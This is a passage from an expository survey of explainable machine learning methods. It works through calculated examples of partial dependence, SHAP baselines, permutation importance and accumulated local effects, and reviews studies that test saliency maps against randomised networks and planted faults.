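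Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of making the model interpretable from the effect of training it with less computing power. Their scaling experiments separate the two better because they compare otherwise similar models with and without the concept module. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The module makes up 4% of the model at eight billion parameters. By extrapolation, its share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

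"Interpretable" has a narrow meaning here. Madsen and colleagues promise reliable answers to specified questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and state that they do not claim people can understand the entire model. The sum above starts from the concept module. The many layers below it determine how strongly each concept is present, and they remain as hard to read as those in any other network. The labels can also be wrong or incomplete. A variable labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender as well. Its contribution would still correctly predict the effect of suppressing the variable, but a reader who relied on the label would misunderstand why the output changed. The equation holds whatever the concepts are called, so people can find such an error only by comparing the label with the texts that activate the variable.

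## Calculated examples of general-purpose methods going wrong

Small models with known formulas can show what a method's failure looks like to someone reading the output, which a theorem proving that the method fails for some models may not do. In most of the examples below, the software calculates correctly but applies a default that does not suit the case, and someone who knew the subject would have chosen differently.

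### An average that hides an effect

Suppose the two-feature model $f = 0.5 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$ predicts the probability that a patient recovers. Let $x_1$ be +1 for patients who take a drug and −1 for those who do not, and let $x_2$ be +1 for carriers of a gene variant and −1 for everyone else. All four combinations are equally common. The partial dependence plot for the drug then has two points:

$$PD(+1) = \tfrac12(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, \qquad PD(-1) = \tfrac12(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.$$

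The plot is flat at 0.5, but the drug raises the predicted probability from 0.2 to 0.8 in carriers and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in the other half of the patients. An analyst who takes the flat line to mean that the drug is unimportant may drop $x_1$ and train a new model on the gene variant alone. The new model can do no better than predict each group's average, which is 0.5 in both groups, so every prediction is off by 0.3.

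The plot correctly shows how the average prediction would change if everybody took the drug. Plotting a separate curve for each patient answers the question the analyst had in mind. Half the curves rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and half fall from 0.8 to 0.2, forming an obvious cross.

Goldstein and colleagues, who proposed these curves, found a similar pattern in a clinical trial of depression treatments. They fitted a flexible model to data from 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The average curve for treatment was flat, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores on a standard depression scale by anything from −3 to +3 points, a clinically significant range. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for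 unmarried ones.

The curves alone do not show which of the 37 recorded characteristics separates the rising ones from the falling ones. A clinician can suggest which to try first, and can judge whether marital status is a plausible reason for the difference or a proxy for something else, such as age. The curves also describe a model fitted to few patients, not the patients. Goldstein and colleagues therefore hid the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data in which treatment had the same effect on everyone. The real plot was clearly identifiable, whereas a random guess would pick it only one time in 20. *VINE* (2019) points out that with thousands of cases the curves overlap and hide each other, and that they keep the other weaknesses of partial dependence plots.

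### The baseline

An attribution compares a case with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change every score. For a carrier who takes the drug, the SHAP scores given earlier were 0.15 for each feature, with the average of all patients as the baseline. The same formula gives quite different scores when the baseline is a single reference patient.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the drug | Score of the gene variant |
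|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Non-carrier without the drug | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier without the drug | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Non-carrier with the drug | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each row is correct, since its scores add up to the difference between 0.8 and the output at the baseline. A physician deciding whether to continue the drug would want to compare this patient with the same patient untreated, as the third row does. Software cannot infer from the data which comparison the physician needs, so it uses its developers' default baseline, often the average of a dataset or a row of zeros. Zero is not a neutral value for many medical measurements. For example, a blood potassium level of zero is fatal.

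*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The version that measures scores against zero had 43% lower odds of a "clear" rating than the average explanation, although it did best on a common automatic test of faithfulness. The version with the highest ratings draws every absent feature separately from the data, which removes all correlations between them. No version reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy. The ratings are therefore a poor reason to prefer the top-rated version, particularly as it gives the model many combinations of values that never occur.

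### Patients who cannot exist

Blood pressure readings show what goes wrong with such combinations. A reading consists of the systolic pressure $S$, the peak when the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure $D$, the low point between beats. Take four patients with readings of 100/70, 120/80, 160/100 and 200/120, and suppose that their risks of a stroke are 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Three simple models reproduce these risks exactly:

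$$A = \tfrac14 S - 20, \qquad B = \tfrac12 D - 30, \qquad C = \tfrac34 S - D.$$

Suppose we measure the importance of diastolic pressure by shuffling its values among the patients, as Rudin and colleagues did with the credit features. Shuffling can produce 12 new combinations, and three (100/100, 100/120 and 120/120) are impossible because the low point cannot equal or exceed the peak. Others, such as 200/70, are possible but unlike any patient's in the data.

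| Model | Predicted risk at 120/80 (real patient) | At 200/70 (made by shuffling) | At 100/120 (impossible) | Average error after shuffling diastolic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 5% | 0 points |
| B | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10.6 points |
| C | 10% | 80% | −45% | 21.3 points |

There is no reason in the data to prefer one model to another, but the importance of diastolic pressure ranges from zero to more than 21 points. These figures depend entirely on what the models predict for patients who are not in the data. A physician would reject a reading of 100/120. A physician would also know that the two pressures usually rise together, so it makes little sense to vary one while holding the other fixed.

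*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explained why this problem affects ordinary trained models. Its example is a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model must extrapolate, and its predictions for them depend more on the type of model than on the data. The 2021 journal version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

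They tested the explanation on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, but the first two had a correlation of 0.9. In 50 simulations with 2,000 cases each, shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three in both random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. The pair often ranked above a feature with a larger weight. Without the correlation, the rankings were correct.

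A simpler simulation showed how a random forest can make an irrelevant feature appear to matter. Only the first of two correlated features affected the outcome, and the data lay along a diagonal from "both low" to "both high". Individual trees could split the data on either feature with similar results. In the empty corner where the first feature was high and the second low, some trees therefore predicted outcomes from the high end of the diagonal and others from the low end. Shuffling the second feature moved cases into such corners and so changed the forest's predictions. Neural networks failed in a different way: when a hundred were trained on such data, their predictions differed from one another much more in the corners than along the diagonal.

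Linear regression ranked the features correctly in these simulations, but a simple formula does not guarantee sensible importance scores. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to a well-known dataset of Boston house values, which are in thousands of dollars and average 22.5. One house was worth 8.8 and the model predicted 6.0, yet SHAP gave the local tax rate a score of 448. SHAP computed this score by combining features of different houses, and the model predicted a value of −1,000 for one combination. A property valuer would have dismissed that prediction, but the usual bar chart shows only the scores. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

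One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are otherwise similar. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the values to a common bell-shaped scale, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the part left unexplained. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of one zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. Hooker and Mentch also suggest dropping the feature, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy falls.

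Unlike plain shuffling, both remedies measure only what a feature adds to the others. If two laboratory values carry the same information, the model can do without either one, so both may appear unimportant. Dropping them together would show that they matter, but someone has to know to group them.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence plots have the same problem, as the example of height and walking speed showed. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed a replacement called accumulated local effects, which changes each case's values only slightly.

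To draw the curve for systolic pressure, one divides the observed range into narrow intervals, say from 120 to 125, from 125 to 130 and so on. For each patient in an interval, one runs the model twice, with systolic pressure at the upper and at the lower end, and leaves the other features alone. The average difference between the two outputs is the local effect in that interval. Adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve, apart from a constant that centres it:

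$$\widehat{ALE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,\text{rest}}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of the $n_k$ patients whose systolic pressure lies between $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. The method uses a patient with a reading of 122/80 to represent readings of 120/80 and 125/80, but never 200/80.

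For each patient, the accumulated local effects method takes the difference between two runs with the same diastolic pressure, so whatever that pressure adds to the output cancels out. Averaging the model's output over all real patients whose systolic pressure is near 160 would also avoid impossible patients, but the curve would mix the two effects because those patients also have high diastolic pressure.

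Apley tested the method on 200 points close to a diagonal, with an outcome equal to $x_1 + x_2^2$. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the accumulated curves were close to the true straight line and parabola, while the partial dependence plots were far off because they averaged in predictions from corners that contained no data. Neural networks gave similar results in 50 repetitions. The method also needs less computation, because it runs the model twice per case, while partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve.

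The accumulated curve does not solve the first problem in this section. In the drug example, taking the drug changes the output by +0.6 for carriers and −0.6 for the others, which averages to zero, so the curve is as flat as the partial dependence plot. The method also cannot separate features that always move together. For the three blood pressure models, the curve for diastolic pressure is flat in A, rises in B and falls in C, because even a small step in one pressure alone moves off the line that contains all the patients. Importance scores built on the method also need care. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two, and one ranked the features in Hooker and Mentch's simulation wrongly.

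### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP has to fill in the features it has not yet revealed, and researchers disagree about how. Interventional (or marginal) SHAP draws them from the whole dataset and ignores the revealed values, which breaks the correlations between features. Observational (or conditional) SHAP draws them only from cases that resemble the patient in the revealed features, which preserves them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential one in the method, and notes that the two versions agree only when features are independent.

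The two versions can give very different results for the blood pressure models. For the patient with a reading of 200/120, each model predicts a risk of 30%. The average prediction is 16.25%, so there are 13.75 percentage points to divide between the two pressures. In a linear model, the version that breaks correlations gives each feature its weight times its distance from its average, which is 145 for systolic and 92.5 for diastolic pressure. In the version that respects correlations, revealing either pressure determines the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all 13.75 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each pressure half.

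| Model | Breaking correlations: systolic | Breaking correlations: diastolic | Respecting correlations: systolic | Respecting correlations: diastolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.75 | 0 | 6.875 | 6.875 |
| B | 0 | 13.75 | 6.875 | 6.875 |
| C | 41.25 | −27.5 | 6.875 | 6.875 |

The left half of the table distinguishes the three models but requires running them on impossible patients. The right half avoids such patients but does not distinguish the models, and it gives credit to diastolic pressure in model A, which never uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is better in general, because the first describes the model and the second describes the data.

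Health survey records of 25,535 people illustrate how respecting correlations between features changes an explanation. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without using body mass index. When body mass index was included in the explanation anyway, the version that respects correlations gave it credit and lowered the scores of the other features. This can help reveal whether a model relies indirectly on a feature its developers excluded, such as race, although a simple check of correlations would also work.

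In two further examples from Chen and colleagues, each version worked better for one task. The first task was to show loan applicants what to change to lower their predicted risk of default. Setting features to their averages in order of importance lowered the risk much faster when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. This is unsurprising, since the test also changes one feature at a time and leaves correlated ones alone, which real applicants may be unable to do. For the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. A model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group missed some of the 40, and the version that respects correlations recovered more of them by spreading credit across correlated genes. Training a different linear model that shares weight among correlated genes worked about as well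 and took seconds instead of six hours.

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software packages use the version that breaks correlations, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the version that respects them as the standard. The original work by Lundberg and Lee partly explains the confusion, because it defined SHAP as the version that respects correlations but approximated it with the one that breaks them. The choice of version can reverse a conclusion, so a report of "SHAP values" is incomplete unless it names the version used.

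Knowing the field helps in choosing the question, and one variant of SHAP also requires knowledge of causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the hidden features according to what would happen if someone changed the revealed ones. Suppose a model uses blood pressure but not body weight. Weight receives part of the credit if it affects blood pressure, but none if the two are correlated only because a third factor influences both. The correlation can be the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires medical knowledge, and errors in that knowledge will make the scores wrong.

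### What counts as one feature

The disagreement over blood pressure disappears if the reading counts as a single feature. The pair 200/120 then gets a score of 13.75 in all three models, whichever version of SHAP one uses. Shuffling also cannot create an impossible reading, because the two numbers move together. A general-purpose method treats every column of a table as a feature, but the number of columns a measurement occupies may depend only on how a hospital's database stores it. A physician would group the two pressures, and could also group several blood tests that measure the function of one organ.

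The choice of units, which is easy to overlook, can also change which feature seems more important. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, describe a linear model that sorts objects by length and weight. If the score rises by 0.3 per decimetre and 1 per kilogram, weight seems more important. But when length is measured in metres, the same model has a length coefficient of 3, so length seems more important. Gradients also change with the units, but shuffling and SHAP results do not, because they measure the effect of differences that occur in the data.

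Rescaling all features to a common spread removes the dependence on units, but someone must still judge which differences matter, because a typical difference in the data may be trivial or serious in practice. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest that an expert should set the smallest meaningful difference for each feature. If a rule covers a range of 10 metres and 50 kilograms, and differences below 2 metres and 5 kilograms do not matter, the range contains 5 meaningful steps in length and 10 in weight, so it is wider in weight. If the smallest meaningful difference in weight is instead 25 kilograms, the range contains only 2 steps in weight and is wider in length.

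### Labels that readers cannot read

A default can also spoil an explanation even when every score is correct. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined SHAP and LIME charts for classifiers that detect hateful or offensive posts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. All four languages are written from right to left, and in all but Hebrew the letters of a word join and change shape. The charts showed the letters in the wrong order and, in Urdu, Arabic and Persian, disconnected. Both methods had the same fault because it came from Matplotlib, the general plotting library that draws the labels.

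To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels, had text-recognition software read them back and counted the errors. An error rate of 0 means the software recovered every character, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost none. They also tested a common workaround, rearranging the letters before passing them to the library, and repeated the test with a version of the library released in June 2026.

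| Language | Old library, default | Old library, workaround | New library, default | New library, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it substitutes special characters that the usual Urdu font does not contain. The new library largely fixes the default, and the remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu mostly come from the limits of the recognition software. But the library also reorders text that the workaround has already reordered, so programs that used the workaround to draw correct Arabic labels now draw unreadable ones after an update, without any error message.

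Anyone who reads Urdu would have noticed the problem in the first chart, even without knowing machine learning, but a developer who does not read Urdu sees a normal-looking chart with plausible bars. An Urdu reader would also have objected to the default in many language models of splitting words into pieces and treating each piece as a feature. A fragment of a word has no valid form of its own in Arabic script, so Zia and Malik used whole words. Their software draws the labels correctly with either version of the library, but its charts still run from left to right. They have not yet tested whether native readers understand these charts better.

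## Controlled tests of attributions and heat maps

Anyone can check an explanation of the blood pressure models against a one-line formula, but nobody can say beforehand which pixels a correct heat map should highlight for a network that classifies photographs. Researchers therefore create cases in which they know part of the answer. They may destroy what a network has learned, which should change its heat maps. Or they may train a network on pictures with a planted cue, which the heat maps should then highlight. Theorems imply that some methods must fail on some models, but tests like these are needed to find out whether the methods fail on networks that people actually train.

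### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew a heat map for a picture, replaced learned weights in the network with random numbers, and drew the map again. If the map looks the same when all the weights are random, it contains no information about what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone find a fault in the network.

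The main experiment randomised Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. Smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing went through the same procedure. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions because it combines the activations of the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies small filters across the whole picture). Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures.

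Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores, which compares the order of the pixels, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird survived because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and a baseline, usually a black image. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and multiply each by its gradient:

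| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Gradient, random network | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.16 |

Both maps highlight the two bright pixels because a black pixel scores zero regardless of the network. The signs of the scores depend on the network, but a viewer who looks only at colour strength will miss the difference.

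In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones.

The failing methods produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues derived why this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout an even patch of sky and changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up in the map. The map seems plausible because people expect a classifier to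 rely on the bird. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS objected that the maps only somewhat resembled an edge detector's output, and that the differences might reflect the model. This objection weakens the comparison with edge detectors but not the results of the randomisation.

### Disputes about the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some methods may have failed because of the pictures used in the tests rather than a lack of faithfulness. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network would highlight the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so its map can look similar even if the method is sensitive to the model.

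To separate these possibilities, Yona and Greenfeld built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to tell good methods from bad ones. Their result does not help with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, where guided backpropagation may still produce the same map whether or not the network works.

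Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more technical problem. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity, a score close to 0 for unrelated images and equal to 1 for identical ones. For a patch in which two maps $A$ and $B$ have the same average, it is

$$\frac{c + 2r\,s_A s_B}{c + s_A^2 + s_B^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the maps, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their standard deviations, and $c$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and $c$ is 0.001. Two maps with a correlation of 0.8 then have a similarity of 0.80, while two maps of independent noise have a similarity of 0.01. A method that returned random noise would pass the test with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of the reason why they did so well.

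Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should score near zero before and after randomization. This argument doesn't cover the last step of the 2018 test, in which even the lowest layers are random, but it makes the earlier steps hard to interpret. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of a picture and checked whether blurring the highest-scoring parts changed the output most, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. However, a partly blurred picture may be unlike anything in the training data, which weakens this test.

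Later work has mostly kept the principle but changed the procedure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), one of several re-tests, found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, though their behaviour depended on how the random numbers were drawn. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version of the test that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased comparison of two maps.

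Researchers still routinely use the original test, and sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but maps of pure noise would have changed too. If a map stays the same after complete randomisation on the pictures a user cares about, that is good evidence against the method for that use. A change shows only that the method has not failed in this particular way.

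### Planting known faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps can reveal a model's faults. They planted four faults in image classifiers and examined more than a dozen attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

To create the first fault, a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. The maps highlighted the background. Their structural similarity to the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, although they built that expected map partly from each method's own output for the bare background. Against a stricter target, with all the importance on the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored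 below 0.1.

The methods did worse on the other faults. When 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Guided backpropagation and several related methods again missed the fault when the upper layers of a network had random weights. The study explains this by citing a proof that, as these methods work back through the layers, their calculations approach a state in which any signal from above produces the same pattern and only its strength varies.

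The remaining fault was a picture from the wrong domain, such as a piece of clothing given to a network trained on digits. The gradient map from that network and the map from a network trained on clothing had a similarity of 0.7, but the rank correlation of their pixels was 0.001. A person comparing the two maps would see a strong resemblance, even though they rank the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

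Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or random weights, but mainly because they knew enough about dogs to see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and less because of the maps. For the model with the background shortcut, most testers noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, yet the median ratings for the three kinds of map were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues note that it is unclear what people would rely on in a task where they lack such knowledge.

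### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the background test, a developer who receives a model from someone else generally does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore compared known with unknown shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the stage of bone development, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In some training sets they added a hospital's tag to all the pictures of one class, and in others a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background.

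They also verified that the networks had learned the shortcut. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to a picture from another class switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The table gives structural similarities for the hand X-rays with the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
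|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged picture, faulty network: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged picture, normal network: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged picture: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag even when the network ignores it, though somewhat less strongly than when the network uses it. For the dog photographs, the difference nearly disappeared. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for the faulty network and 0.73 for the normal one, and the plain gradient scored higher for the normal network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a shortcut. Covering the tag and running the network again tests this more directly.

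The bottom row simulates a developer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. The figure for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, since that method's maps hardly differ between the networks. The other figures are harder to interpret. They are below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the study's scale, so those maps did differ. But a developer usually has only one network and so can't make this comparison, and a different map of an untagged hand does not point to a tag. With the blurred background, all four methods struggled even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

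Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but missed the blur. When they supplied only clinical concepts, it could not distinguish the faulty network from the normal one. Listing the training pictures that most influenced a prediction also helped only if the user chose a picture that contained the cue.

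In the accompanying experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The medians below are for the faulty model, on a scale where 5 means the person would "definitely" recommend it.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
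| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues state that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A radiologist can say at once that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with bone age, but may not think to test for a blur or, as in a real hip-fracture model the paper cites, for the type of scanner.

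### Models trained to behave abnormally

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting points. Ten of the abnormal models were trained unusually throughout, for example on noisy pictures, and most of these were noticeably less accurate. The other 14 had subtler abnormalities. Six contained a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model misclassify any picture containing it. Four were trained on pictures with the number of the correct class printed in a corner, three were trained without any pictures from one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces.

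Denain and Steinhardt tested four attribution methods and caricatures, which are generated images that exaggerate what a layer responds to in a given picture. For each picture, they scored the suspect model by measuring how far its visualisation was from those of the normal models and dividing this by the average distance between the normal models' visualisations. Distances of 0.36 and 0.30, for example, give a score of 1.2. A method counted as detecting a suspect model if the model's average score over 50 pictures was higher than every normal model's.

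| Method | Unusual training throughout (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary accuracy check would have raised suspicion about most models in the first column. Even the best method detected only half of the 14 subtler ones. No method detected a missing class, although the model's accuracy on that class was zero.

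Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the visualisations could identify the pictures that make a model misbehave. They mixed 40 normal pictures with 40 that triggered the abnormal behaviour, and computed the probability that a random abnormal picture would score higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. All four attribution methods reached at least 94% for every backdoor. For the printed numbers, Grad-CAM reached 53% to 55%. Integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% when up to half of the training pictures had a number, but only 42% when all of them did. Across all methods and faults, more than half of the results were between 40% and 60%.

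The test was deliberately easy. Real models differ in much more than their starting points, so an abnormal one would stand out less, and somebody has to think of the abnormal pictures before a method can score them. Poor results on this test are therefore more informative than good ones. Caricatures may have missed the absent class because a network learns nearly all the same internal features from the other 999 classes. If so, the visualisation showed the layer accurately but was no use for finding the fault.

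This reasoning also partly answers a wider objection to planted faults, that a tag or a printed number is cruder than the shortcuts models learn on their own. If a method misses a crude fault, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle one. But a method that finds a crude fault may still miss a subtle one, so the success with sky and bamboo backgrounds is only weak evidence about faint or scattered cues.

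Planting a cue does not fully determine the right explanation. The network that could tell sky from bamboo might have used the animals as well, in which case a map that highlighted both would be faithful but score badly against the strict target. The 2022 study provides better evidence because it checked that its cue could override the rest of the picture, but this doesn't prove that the network used nothing else. These studies also cover only image classifiers. Separately, people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

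### A model with known importances

Tabular data allow a cleaner comparison, because some accurate models for tables are interpretable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had had a heart attack. One of their ten models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features, so its overall importance scores can be calculated directly from the model rather than estimated. The researchers applied LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that needs only a model's outputs, to this model and compared the resulting feature rankings with the exact ranking.

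The measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Method | Cases explained | $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | Any number tested | about 0.63 | 81% |

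KernelSHAP improved with more samples, but LIME did not. The overlap between LIME's ten strongest features and the true ten was 0.45, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. This means that about four of LIME's ten features did not belong, and nothing in the list would show a physician which ones.

Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of importance, since neither method was designed to reproduce this model's own scores. More sampling would not remove that part. But users who read a ranking as "what the model relies on most" usually have no particular definition in mind, so the gap matters to them whatever its cause. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found the interpretable model about as accurate as the others and concluded, like Rudin, that there was no need to estimate its explanation.

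### Disagreement between methods

The same figures limit how much LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree with each other. With 500 samples, on a model whose true ranking is available, KernelSHAP put 6.5% of the pairs in the wrong order and LIME put 18.7% in the wrong order. The two methods would therefore order 12.2% of the pairs differently if LIME made all of KernelSHAP's mistakes, and 25.2% if they had no mistakes in common.

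Binder and colleagues write that heat maps, too, normally differ significantly between methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) shows an example from a test with planted backgrounds. Integrated gradients highlighted both the object and the sky in one picture, while a smoothed and squared version of the same method highlighted the sky. A developer looking for a shortcut would probably have found it with the second map but might have missed it with the first.

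Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as a gradient and a SHAP score do. The explanation of a prediction therefore depends on the choice of method, which the model does not determine. Users can't resolve the disagreement by accepting the result most methods give, because several methods may share a fault, as guided backpropagation and its relatives do.

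### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

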